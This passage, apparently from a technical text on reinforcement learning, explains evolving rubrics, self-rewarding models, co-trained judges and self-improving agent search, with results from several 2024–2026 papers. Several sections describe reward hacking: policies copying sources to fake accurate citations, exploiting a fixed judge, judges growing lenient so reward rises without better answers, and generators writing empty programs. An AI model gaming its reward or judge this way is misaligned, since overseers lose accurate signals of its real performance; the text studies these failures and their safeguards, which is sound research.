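| Recommends aspirin | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Advantage** | | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

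Three of the criteria affect all four scores equally, so subtracting the average removes their effect. Using only the second criterion would give scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and leave the advantages unchanged. Once every answer lists the warning signs, every score is 0.8 and every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from this question, even though none of the answers explains how to take a temperature.

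### Evolving criteria in DR Tulu

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and write long answers with citations. Before training, a language model wrote permanent criteria for each question from the results of a web search. Each training step then added to them:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, and proposes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or new facts that the existing criteria miss. Negative ones penalise faults, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.
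3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer on the permanent and added criteria, and the policy updates.
4. The program drops any added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. It keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the highest standard deviation.

Rewriting the criteria during training raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with using only the permanent criteria, and the gap widened as training went on. Full training raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of that gain probably didn't depend on rewriting the criteria.

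In a smaller experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of a research field. The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the field's first paper. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The evolving rubric gained a criterion against irrelevant code, and answers containing code became less common than in a run that kept only the initial criterion. This shows that the mechanism can work, but almost any sensible rubric would have improved on that one criterion.

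Ranking criteria by standard deviation favours those that about half the answers meet. If four of eight answers pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, but if only one fails, it is 0.33. A criterion that catches one invented source could therefore lose its place to five criteria about style. Reduced virulence has a similar drawback in evolutionary search.

Dropping a criterion that every answer meets can also let an old fault return. DR Tulu's training included a separate reward for accurate citations, which Shao and colleagues switched off after 650 steps because it had levelled off and was slowing training. Citations later got worse, and the researchers switched the reward back on at step 3,350. The permanent criteria reduce this risk, but they can't cover faults that nobody anticipated.

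### Training the model that writes the criteria

GPT-4.1 did not learn from the criteria it wrote for DR Tulu. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, trained a rubric generator alongside the policy. Both are small sets of adjustable weights added to the same base model. At each step, the policy writes four answers to a medical question and the generator writes four rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge, scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics, and a rubric's reward is the average of four parts:

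- *Discrimination* is the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives the four answers.
- *Diversity* measures how much the criteria differ from one another in meaning.
- *Alignment* is the judge's rating of how closely the rubric resembles a reference rubric written by experts.
- *Constructiveness* is the improvement in an answer's score under the reference rubric after the policy revises it using the new rubric.

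Both models update at every step. Ding and colleagues call this adversarial, but unlike an opponent in min-max training, the generator isn't rewarded for low scores themselves.

They trained on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with expert criteria, and tested on 1,000 of its hardest cases. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. RaR-Medicine is another set of medical questions. FollowBench measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in an instruction, and MT-Bench scores general conversation from 1 to 10.

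| Training | HealthBench (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) | FollowBench (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 | 7.50 |
| Fixed expert criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 6.04 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 | 7.74 |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 6.55 |

Without the reference rubrics, the policy still improved on HealthBench but fell below its starting point on the other three benchmarks. The expert rubrics seem to have kept the generator from drifting towards criteria that helped only on the training task.

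Removing parts of the generator's reward lowered the HealthBench result to between 29.1% and 34.5%. Even an untrained generator produced a better policy than the fixed expert criteria did, so not all of the advantage comes from co-evolution. Ding and colleagues suggest that rubrics from the policy's own base model suit the policy better. Averaging over several rubrics may also help, because the expert criteria provided only one per question.

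The gain over fixed expert criteria was smaller with the 8-billion-parameter model, from 38.3% to 42.3%. Training took 78% longer than with fixed criteria. Each experiment ran only once. One competing method, which gets new criteria from an outside model, scored 8.0% with the smaller model and 37.7% with the larger one, a difference big enough to suggest that single runs may not be reliable.

### Updating the generator when scores level off

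Updating the rubric generator at every step can waste effort if the current rubrics still work. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, use the scores to decide when to update it. Their method, RACE, uses one 8-billion-parameter model as both the policy and the rubric generator, in alternating phases. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge reads the whole rubric and gives each answer a single score.

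During a policy phase, the model writes eight answers to each question, and RACE sorts the groups of answers:

- If the scores differ enough, the policy learns from the group.
- If the scores and the answers are both nearly identical, RACE skips the group.
- If the scores are nearly identical but the answers differ, RACE counts this as a failure of the rubric. It skips the group and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

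RACE starts training the generator on the saved pairs when enough groups have high scores with little variation (initially a running average of 40%). It switches back to training the policy when the generator's reward stops improving. RACE adjusts the thresholds during training to target about 25 policy steps and 12 generator steps at a time.

The generator's reward depends on the gap between the two saved answers' scores. If the old rubric gave a gap of $m_{\text{old}}$ and the new one gives a gap of $m$ in the same direction, the reward is

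$$\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)}$$

limited to between −1 and 1. If the old gap was 0.02, a new gap of 0.04 earns 0.8, and a gap of 0.05 or more earns the full reward. A rubric that reverses the order earns a negative reward. If the old gap was already above 0.05, the new rubric only has to match it, so the generator gains nothing by separating the answers further.

RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates between fixed phases of 50 steps, averaged 71.3, and fixed rubrics from the same base model averaged 70.1. Replacing RACE's switching rule with fixed phases lowered its average to 71.3, and letting the policy learn from every group lowered it to 70.8.

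However, the result depends on the settings. Aiming for phases of 10 and 5 steps gave 71.4, and so did halving the target share of skipped groups. Either change removed nearly all of the advantage over EvoLM. Chen and colleagues also took the baseline results from earlier reports, while their own came from three new runs.

RACE did not stop scores from levelling off. During its training, all eight answers got the same score in 24.5% of groups, with no upward trend. When Chen and colleagues used EvoLM's fixed schedule, the share was 27% to 32% up to step 800 and then rose to 44%. But the average standard deviation of scores within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064 during RACE's training. In 95.5% of the groups with identical scores, every answer scored at least 0.8.

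### Criteria that discriminate but are not valid

A criterion discriminates if some outputs meet it and others don't. It is valid if meeting it makes an output better for the real purpose. Suppose four answers give the dose of a medicine, and only A and B are correct:

| Criterion with positive weight | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
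| Uses bullet points | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expresses no uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The second criterion is irrelevant to accuracy, and the third favours the wrong answers. All three have the same standard deviation, because swapping every pass with a fail leaves it unchanged. A reward based only on standard deviation would therefore be the same for all three.

An invalid criterion can also do damage that lasts after the criterion is gone. If a rubric rewards bullet points, the policy learns to use them everywhere. The criterion then no longer separates good responses from bad ones and drops out, but the policy keeps using bullet points because nothing penalises them.

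Pushing a rubric to separate outputs is riskiest when the outputs are equally good. Eight correct solutions to an easy arithmetic problem deserve the same score. But if their wording differs enough, RACE treats the equal scores as a failure and trains the generator to separate the solutions, which it can do only by using something other than correctness. RACE also uses the old rubric to decide which of the two saved answers should win, although it saved the pair because that rubric could hardly separate the group.

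EvoRubrics has a better safeguard because two parts of its generator's reward use expert rubrics. But these parts assess each rubric as a whole, so individual bad criteria can go undetected. For a question about warning signs of severe throat swelling, one rubric from training deducted 7 points for listing specific warning signs such as stridor (noisy breathing) and 6 for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. It also awarded 8 points for giving examples of emergency warning signs. Unless the plus and minus signs are misprinted, a good answer would lose 13 points on a rubric whose positive criteria total 32 points.

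The methods check new criteria in different ways:

| Work | Check on new criteria during training | Judge during training | Evidence from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | None beyond GPT-4.1's instructions and the spread of scores | GPT-4.1-mini, fixed | Benchmarks with human-written or human-checked criteria |
| Ding and colleagues | Similarity to expert rubrics, and improvement under them | DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | Expert criteria for new questions, and human preferences |
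| Chen and colleagues | Agreement with the old rubric's order | Qwen3-1.7B, fixed | Benchmarks, many with known answers |

Shao and colleagues also had a model with web access check the facts stated in their criteria, and it found no errors in the evolving criteria. But a criterion can be factually correct and still irrelevant to the question.

The comparison with human preferences is the most direct test of validity. On RubricBench, which has 1,147 pairs of answers, a judge using rubrics from the trained EvoRubrics generators agreed with people 51.9% of the time for the smaller model and 52.4% for the larger one. Random guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neither result is clearly better than chance. The pairs must be difficult, because rubrics from much larger models reached only 53.0% at best. Still, the results give little reason to think the generators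 learned what people value in general.

*EvoRubric* (2026), a different method despite its similar name, rewards its generator for producing valid criteria as well as discriminating ones. It keeps a set of base criteria, a verifier and a grader fixed throughout training.

A fixed judge also limits what new criteria can achieve. If the judge can't detect invented sources, adding a criterion against them won't help. Shao and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit its training judge's preferences, and they used different judges for some of their benchmarks. Ding and colleagues used the same judge for training and evaluation, so some of their improvement on HealthBench could come from exploiting that judge.

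Neither the outside benchmarks nor a rubric's accuracy on a fixed test set measures how often the latest rubric misjudges the latest answers. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, an ordinary reward model scored 86.4% and RACE's rubrics scored 49.2%. Yet Chen and colleagues report that the policy trained with the ordinary reward model averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, the worst result in their comparison.

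### Why the reward curve does not measure progress

As with a retrained reward model, scores from before and after a rubric change are not comparable. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria and an early answer meets three, scoring 0.75. A later answer meets all four, but by then the rubric has four more, harder criteria, and the answer meets only one of those. It scores 5 out of 8, or 0.63. The later answer is better by the original four criteria, but its reward is lower.

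The reward can also rise without any improvement in the answers. If the program drops the three hard criteria that the later answer failed, that answer's score rises from 0.63 to 1. Adding a criterion with a negative weight can lower an answer's score without changing the total of the positive weights.

During RACE's training, the share of groups in which every answer scored at least 0.8 stayed close to 75%. This could mean that the policy had stopped improving, or that the answers had improved while the rubrics became more demanding. Training rewards can be misleading even when the set of methods doesn't change. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks.

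To measure progress, engineers can score saved versions of the policy with one rubric that training did not use, applied by a different judge or by people. They can also score each version under every earlier and later rubric, as in a master tournament. This would show whether new criteria reveal faults that old ones missed, and whether the policy has lost abilities that the rubric no longer covers.

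## Generators and judges trained together

The rubric methods changed the criteria but kept the judge fixed. Engineers can also train the judge during the search, alongside the generator that writes the answers. The two may be separate models that learn from each other's outputs, or one model that gets a different prompt for each role.

A judge trained together with its generator always works on the search's current outputs, so its training data don't go out of date between rounds as a reward model's do. It also needs few new labels, because the generator supplies the answers and the judge scores them. If one model does both jobs, engineers don't have to keep a separate reward model in memory, and they can use the method where no stronger judge is available.

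### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Llama 2 70B. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them itself. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the judging prompt, which awards up to five points one at a time. The first point is for relevant information, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for usefully covering its basic elements. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answers it scored higher, and the trained model starts the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran three rounds and report that the model improved at both following instructions and judging.

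But nothing in this loop trains the judge directly, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, a meta-judge, which compares the model's own judgments and picks the better ones to train on. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 this way brought the judge's scores closer to those of human judges. The method also required a new length control, because answers otherwise kept getting longer. The meta-judge is still the same model, so it adds no outside information.

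Mathematics was another weak point of earlier self-rewarding methods, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Training makes the change in log-probability between two answers match the existing difference. If the match is exact, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

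$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^2$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 60% and the right one with probability 40%. Over three rounds, the wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. A right answer that started at 60% would gain in the same way. This kind of self-reward makes the model more consistent, which helps only where its most likely answer is already correct. A judge that reads the answer and reasons about it can disagree with the generator's first guess, but how often it does so correctly has to be measured.

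### Errors that both roles share

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which samples many answers to a problem, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. As a small Qwen model trained this way on mathematics problems, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%. The most common answer was right for about 70% of problems, and this did not improve.

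The rewards can start out more accurate than the labels because a wrong label still penalises other wrong answers. Suppose ten answers to a problem include four copies of one wrong answer, five different wrong answers and one correct answer. TTRL wrongly rewards the four copies and penalises the correct answer, but it correctly penalises the other five, so half the rewards are correct. Training then makes the answers more alike. Once there are nine copies of the wrong answer and one correct answer, all ten rewards are wrong. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap.

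A model that judges its own answers can have the same problem. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft-SVeRL* that the answers a model finds easiest to write may also be the ones it judges most overconfidently. Testing the judge on answers from other models could miss this.

### A reward that rises with leniency

A model that both writes and judges can also earn more reward by becoming less strict. If $\theta$ stands for its parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the generator and $r_\theta$ for the judge's score, the average reward is

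$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r_\theta(y)]$$

and its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla r_\theta(y)\right]$$

The first part makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the second raises the scores of the answers the model already writes. With a separate, fixed judge, the second part is zero.

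In a hypothetical example, the model writes 100 answers and the reward is the share that the judge accepts:

| Situation | Good answers | Accepted answers | Reward | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 (the good ones) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Better answers, same judge | 95 | 95 (the good ones) | 0.95 | 0 |
| Same answers, more lenient judge | 50 | 95 (50 good, 45 bad) | 0.95 | 45 |

The reward nearly doubles in both cases, so the reward curve can't show which one has happened.

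A lenient judge also gives GRPO less to learn from, because more groups of answers get identical scores. If each of eight answers independently has a 50% chance of acceptance, all eight get the same verdict in 0.8% of groups. If the chance is 95%, this happens in 66% of groups.

Common reinforcement learning algorithms treat scores as fixed numbers during an update, so the computed gradient leaves out how changing the judge's weights would change the scores. But if the generator and judge share weights, an update meant to improve the writing can still change how the model judges.

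### Collapses with three different designs

Evaluator collapse happens when a trained judge gives nearly the same verdict to everything and so stops informing the search. The verdict can be acceptance, rejection or something in between, depending on what the training rewards.

Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B model on requests with explicit constraints, such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into a checklist, Command R7B judged its own answers against each item, and the reward depended on how many items it marked as met. They tested the model on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. Without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They describe the drop as consistent with "always-yes collapse", in which the judge accepts almost everything.

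In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to compare them. Tests showed which programs were correct, and both roles were rewarded on that basis, so leniency brought no gain. The judge read two programs and gave each a score $v$ between 0 and 1, and earned more the closer the score was to the truth $y$, which was 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Two other collapses appeared:

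- *Safe scores.* The judge gave every program a score near 0.5, which is never far wrong but carries no information.
- *Empty programs.* When the judge trained on pairs of incorrect programs, the generator could start writing empty or obviously broken ones. The judge recognised these easily and earned a high reward.

In the second collapse, the judge is right every time, but the search produces nothing useful. This is an extreme case of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

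Pan and colleagues observed the opposite of always-yes collapse in a comparison system they built on TTRL. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an answer, judged it, and revised it if the verdict was negative. The most common answer again served as the label for both answering and judging. The judge ended up rejecting nearly everything, including correct answers. Accuracy after revision fell from about 0.45 to nearly zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too.

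Pan and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. Answers that match the majority tend to use similar reasoning, while the others are wrong in many different ways, so the judge learned more about rejecting than accepting. An imbalance in numbers would also favor rejection. If 80% of the examples call for rejection, a judge that rejects everything is right 80% of the time.

### Repairs and their ablations

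Giving the generator and judge separate weights is the most direct protection against leniency. Cooper, for example, trains its reward model separately from the policy. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, gives each role its own parameters and reward. While one role trains, the outputs and rewards stay fixed, so an update can't raise the reward by changing the judge. This doesn't guarantee steady improvement, and two models built from the same base can still share errors.

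When Dash and colleagues kept a single model, they added several safeguards. The model judges each checklist item several times, and the share of yes verdicts determines whether the item counts as met. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers. Recent answers get labels only if the votes are clear. With eight votes, six or more yes votes give a positive label and three or fewer give a negative one. A penalty also lowers the rate of yes verdicts on answers that failed the checklist.

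| Safeguards, after 100 training steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model, no training) | 73.89 |
| Known labels, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Known labels, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Known labels and recent answers, 3 votes | 76.27 |
| Known labels and recent answers, 8 votes | 77.02 |

Each change adds only 0.7 to 0.8 points. With 541 prompts, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the order of the versions is uncertain. These runs also lasted 100 steps, while the version without safeguards trained for 400, so they don't show that the safeguards prevent collapse over 400 steps.

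The heavier penalty may have lowered the score because it also discourages correct judgments. In the published algorithm, the penalty covers every item with at least one yes vote in an answer that failed the checklist as a whole. If an answer meets five of six requirements, the penalty also discourages the judge from accepting the five that were met.

Singh and colleagues used a threshold to stop the judge from giving safe scores. For programs A and B, the judge's reward is

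$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\,\right]\left(1 - |v_i - y_i|\right)$$

where the bracketed condition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. Without that condition, scoring both programs 0.5 always earns 0.5. With it, the same scores earn nothing. Suppose the judge is 60% sure that a program is correct. A score of 1 earns 0.6 on average, which is only slightly better than a guaranteed 0.5 but much better than zero. The drawback is that the judge does best by giving extreme scores even when it is unsure, so a score of 1 doesn't indicate certainty.

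To stop the generator from writing empty programs, Singh and colleagues trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. They also found that training on the generator's current programs gave better results on all three coding benchmarks than training on programs collected beforehand. This supports the main reason for training the two roles together.

Comparing answers also protects against some kinds of leniency. If a judge raises every answer's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Judges that scored programs one at a time often gave most of them the maximum. In one problem, 12 of 16 programs got 10 out of 10, and the program the judge chose was too slow to pass the tests, while a pairwise tournament picked a correct one. Training the judge on pairs also worked better than training it on single programs. On the LiveCodeBench v5 benchmark, the model solved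 53.9% of problems when it used its pairwise judgments to choose among 16 programs, compared with 47.4% for the version trained on single scores.

CoVerRL, Pan and colleagues' own method, balances accepted and rejected examples. For each problem, the model writes 32 solutions and judges up to eight that reach the most common answer. If it rejects half or more of these, CoVerRL skips the problem for that step. Otherwise the judge trains on those solutions as examples to accept, and on an equal number of judgments of the least common answer as examples to reject.

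This version did not collapse, but Pan and colleagues had also switched from PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, to GRPO, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from balancing. Their other ablations changed one part at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after revision for the small Qwen model. MATH500 and AMC contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

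| Training | MATH500 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 65.0 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| CoVerRL | 71.9 | 38.6 | 33.6 |
| CoVerRL, all problems kept | 70.3 | 38.1 | 29.4 |
| CoVerRL, judge not trained | 64.6 | 34.4 | 29.3 |
| CoVerRL, revision not trained | 68.4 | 35.2 | 25.4 |

Training the judge mattered more than using it to filter out problems. Without judge training, revised answers were barely better than first attempts.

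### A stable judge can still be wrong

Dash and colleagues also used the starting model as a frozen judge, which can't become more lenient. This prevented the collapse but gave the generator nothing useful to learn from. After 200 steps, the generator scored 73.83% on IFEval, practically the same as before training. With the same checklists, a stronger judge with 20 billion parameters raised the score to 82.41%, and one with 120 billion raised it to 84.00%.

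The judge in CoVerRL improved during training but still missed about half of the small Qwen model's wrong solutions. It caught about 22% of them at the start and nearly 50% by the end, while rejecting only about 5% of the correct ones.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide this. A judge that accepts everything is right as often as the generator is, so it scores well on easy problems. On hard problems, a judge that rejects everything scores even better. The table compares the judging accuracy of CoVerRL's largest model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, with the accuracy of always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is higher. It assumes that the judge was tested on the model's first answers. AIME24 is a set of hard competition problems.

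| Benchmark | First answers correct (%) | Judge's verdicts correct (%) | Best constant verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 76.8 (accept all) |
| AMC | 47.6 | 70.9 | 52.4 (reject all) |
| GPQA | 36.2 | 58.4 | 63.8 (reject all) |
| AIME24 | 14.6 | 58.8 | 85.4 (reject all) |

The trained judge is clearly useful on the first two benchmarks. On the other two it is less accurate than rejecting everything, although giving every answer the same verdict would give the search no information. If it accepted nearly all the correct answers on AIME24, it must also have accepted almost half of the wrong ones. Before training, its accuracy on MATH500 was 54.0%, little better than the 50.1% it would have scored by accepting all its answers.

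### Labels from outside the pair

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a self-judging model when it has no outside preferences to learn from. Their model trains on mathematics and coding problems with known answers, on sets of answers ranked by preference, and on open-ended requests for which it scores its own answers. When it judges the ranked sets, it is rewarded for matching the preferred order, as measured by Kendall's $\tau$. This is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the correct order is A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so $\tau = 1/3$. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on the first two kinds of data, so that it learns to judge before its scores count as rewards.

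They tested judging on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons:

| Training data | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.22 |
| Problems and self-scored requests | 62.39 |
| Preferences and self-scored requests | 84.70 |
| Preferences and problems | 85.15 |
| Preferences only (separate reward model) | 83.55 |

Without preference data, the judge remained poor. Lu and colleagues conclude that human preference data appear essential for a model that starts without instruction training. However, they say the rankings come from human or AI preferences, and one of their datasets, UltraFeedback, has ratings from GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that preferences from outside the model help, and these need not come from people.

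It also gives little evidence that judging its own answers made the model a better judge. The 85.15% score that Lu and colleagues highlight comes from a run without open-ended requests, so the model never rewarded its own answers in that run.

The critic used to train *Kimi K2*, a model with over a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gets outside information from preference data and from tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the critic learns from the preference data first. During reinforcement learning, it compares the model's answers to open-ended requests in pairs, using general rubrics, rubrics designed to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that people wrote for particular requests. The model also works on the checkable tasks during this stage, and training continually updates the critic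 using the model's current attempts at them.

This gives the critic reliable labels on current outputs without new human work, but only for tasks that a program can check. Any improvement in its judgment of essays depends on how well the skill transfers. URPO's results offer some indirect evidence of transfer. Adding mathematics and coding problems to the preference data raised the RewardBench score by 1.6 points compared with the separate reward model. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 63.8% to 73.7%, while accuracy on reasoning comparisons fell from 86.8% to 84.9%.

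## Replacing the judge at checkpoints in self-improving search

If the judge changes at every training step, the standard changes too, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score means better work. Engineers can instead freeze the judge for a while, then replace it only if another judge does better on labelled examples. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme for agents that edit their own code. An agent here is a language model together with the instructions and programs that direct it.

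A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical versions test each change instead, usually against a fixed benchmark. As the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains, improvement stalls once the agent has learned everything the benchmark can distinguish. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) therefore lets the judge evolve along with the agent.

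### An archive, a frozen judge and a checkpoint

The search keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains the code for several roles, such as a writer of scientific papers and a reviewer, along with a "meta-agent" that can edit all of it. The weights of the underlying language model never change.

An epoch is the stretch of search between two checkpoints, and the judge stays the same throughout it. Slightly simplified, the search runs as follows:

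```
archive = {starting workspace}
judge   = starting reviewer
for each epoch:
    until the next checkpoint, do one of these:
        - pick a promising workspace, copy it, and let its
          meta-agent edit the copy; add the copy to the archive
        - run a workspace on one task and record pass or fail,
          using a test if there is one and the frozen judge if not
    challenger = reviewer in the archive with the best anchor score
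    if challenger scores higher than judge:
        judge = challenger
        erase every pass or fail that the old judge gave
return the workspace with the best score
```

The search chooses which workspace to copy based on the combined success rate of each workspace and all its descendants. If a workspace passed 4 of 10 tasks and its two children passed 8 and 9 of 10, the combined rate is 21 out of 30, or 70%. A mediocre workspace is therefore more likely to be copied again if its descendants do well. The choice is partly random, so workspaces with few results can also be copied.

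The anchor stays the same throughout the search. For paper reviewers, it contains real papers with their accept or reject decisions, and for proof graders, proofs that people have marked. Iacob and colleagues rank the candidate judges by a cautious score, the accuracy that a judge exceeds with 95% probability given its results so far. A judge that was right on 80 of 100 examples scores about 0.73, while one that was right on 9 of 10 scores 0.64. The second has higher observed accuracy but too few results to be promoted.

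The meta-agent receives results only from training tasks. The search uses separate validation tasks to choose among workspaces, and the final results come from a third set.

### Why the old judge's scores have to go

Suppose a lenient judge passes agent A on 18 of 20 attempts. A stricter judge then replaces it and passes A on 8 of 20 new attempts. The stricter judge also passes agent B, which was created after the change, on 12 of 20 attempts.

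| Agent | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Rate with scores mixed | Rate under strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 65% | 40% |
| B | – | 12 of 20 | 60% | 60% |

When the scores are mixed, A ranks first although the current judge scores B clearly higher. At a 40% pass rate, A's average takes 30 verdicts from the strict judge to fall to B's level. During that time the search keeps making copies of A. The error also spreads through the archive, because A's old passes count towards the success rates of all its ancestors.

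Rescaling the old scores wouldn't solve this, because the strict judge may have learned to detect a fault that A's work has and another agent's doesn't. No single adjustment would then be right for both.

RQGM deletes only the scores that depended on the old judge. It keeps test results and anchor results, and it can give the new judge stored outputs instead of running the agents again. It rescores a workspace only when the search returns to it, which saves effort on workspaces that are no longer promising.

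Iacob and colleagues compared the archive's ranking before and after a replacement. Without erasure, the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher, so the new judge barely affected the order. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. This shows that erasure gives the new judge influence, but not that the new order is better. In a separate ablation with a smaller model, the reviewer's accuracy on the anchor was 95.0% with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of about 10 points.

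### What the promotion rule guarantees

Let $Q(e)$ be the true accuracy of judge $e$ on the anchor's task and $b(e)$ its measured score. Suppose that every measured score is within $\eta$ of the true one. A new judge wins promotion only if $b(\text{new}) > b(\text{old})$, so

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge b(\text{new}) - \eta \ge b(\text{old}) - \eta \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

With $\eta = 0.03$, a promotion can lower the true accuracy by at most 0.06. For example, an old judge with a true accuracy of 0.80 might have a measured accuracy of 0.77, while a new one with a true accuracy of 0.745 might have a measured accuracy of 0.775. The new judge would replace the old one although its true accuracy is 0.055 lower. To be certain of an improvement, engineers would need a measured lead of more than 0.06.

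The losses need not add up over several replacements. If nobody measures the judges again, each promoted judge has a higher measured score than all its predecessors, so the last one is still at most 0.06 worse than the first. New measurements between checkpoints can let the losses add up, because they can lower the score a challenger has to beat.

An $\eta$ of 0.03 is optimistic for the main runs, whose anchors had 100 validation examples for each kind of judge. The judge that was right on 80 of 100 has a cautious score of 0.73, which is 0.07 below its observed accuracy. At that accuracy, reducing the gap to 0.03 would take around 500 examples. Choosing the best of many challengers on a reused anchor also makes the winner look better than it is.

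If every candidate judge gives fixed verdicts and judges the whole anchor, $Q$ can be the share of the anchor's 100 examples that a judge gets right. Then $\eta$ is zero and each replacement is a real improvement, but only on those examples.

### The cost of rescoring

Frequent replacement would waste much of the search, because each one can invalidate everything recorded so far. RQGM therefore spaces its checkpoints further and further apart. If each checkpoint comes $\rho$ times as late as the one before, the total number of scores exposed to erasure over $B$ evaluations is at most

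$$\frac{\rho B}{\rho - 1}$$

For $B = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 2$, the limit is 2,000 rescorings. Checkpoints after evaluations 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 require at most 1,023, while a checkpoint after every evaluation could require 500,500. Lowering $\rho$ to 1.5 allows more frequent checkpoints but raises the limit to 3,000.

The drawback is that each judge stays in place for longer than the last. The main runs had 12,288 evaluations and checkpoints at powers of two, so the final judge was used from evaluation 8,192 to the end, a third of the search. A frozen judge could lose accuracy as the agents' work changes, as Wolf and colleagues' reward models did within a round. The longest epoch also comes when the agents are most capable.

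### How much better the agents became

The main comparison is with HGM-H, a similar search in which the judge stays fixed. The table shows the best agent for each task. DeepSWE and Polyglot are programming benchmarks, and the proof scores are out of 7.

| Task | RQGM | HGM-H | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, tasks solved | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.8% (GPT-6 Astra with a standard program) |
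| Polyglot, tasks solved | 71.7% | 69.9% | – |
| Papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers | 40.5% | 21.8% | – |
| Proofs, average mark from three graders | 4.33 | 3.73 | 4.07 (prover that people designed) |
| Proofs, without RQGM's own grader | 4.03 | 3.60 | 4.08 (prover that people designed) |

Each of these comparisons with HGM-H uses one search per method, so none measures how much the result would vary between searches. The university also calls the work preliminary in its announcement.

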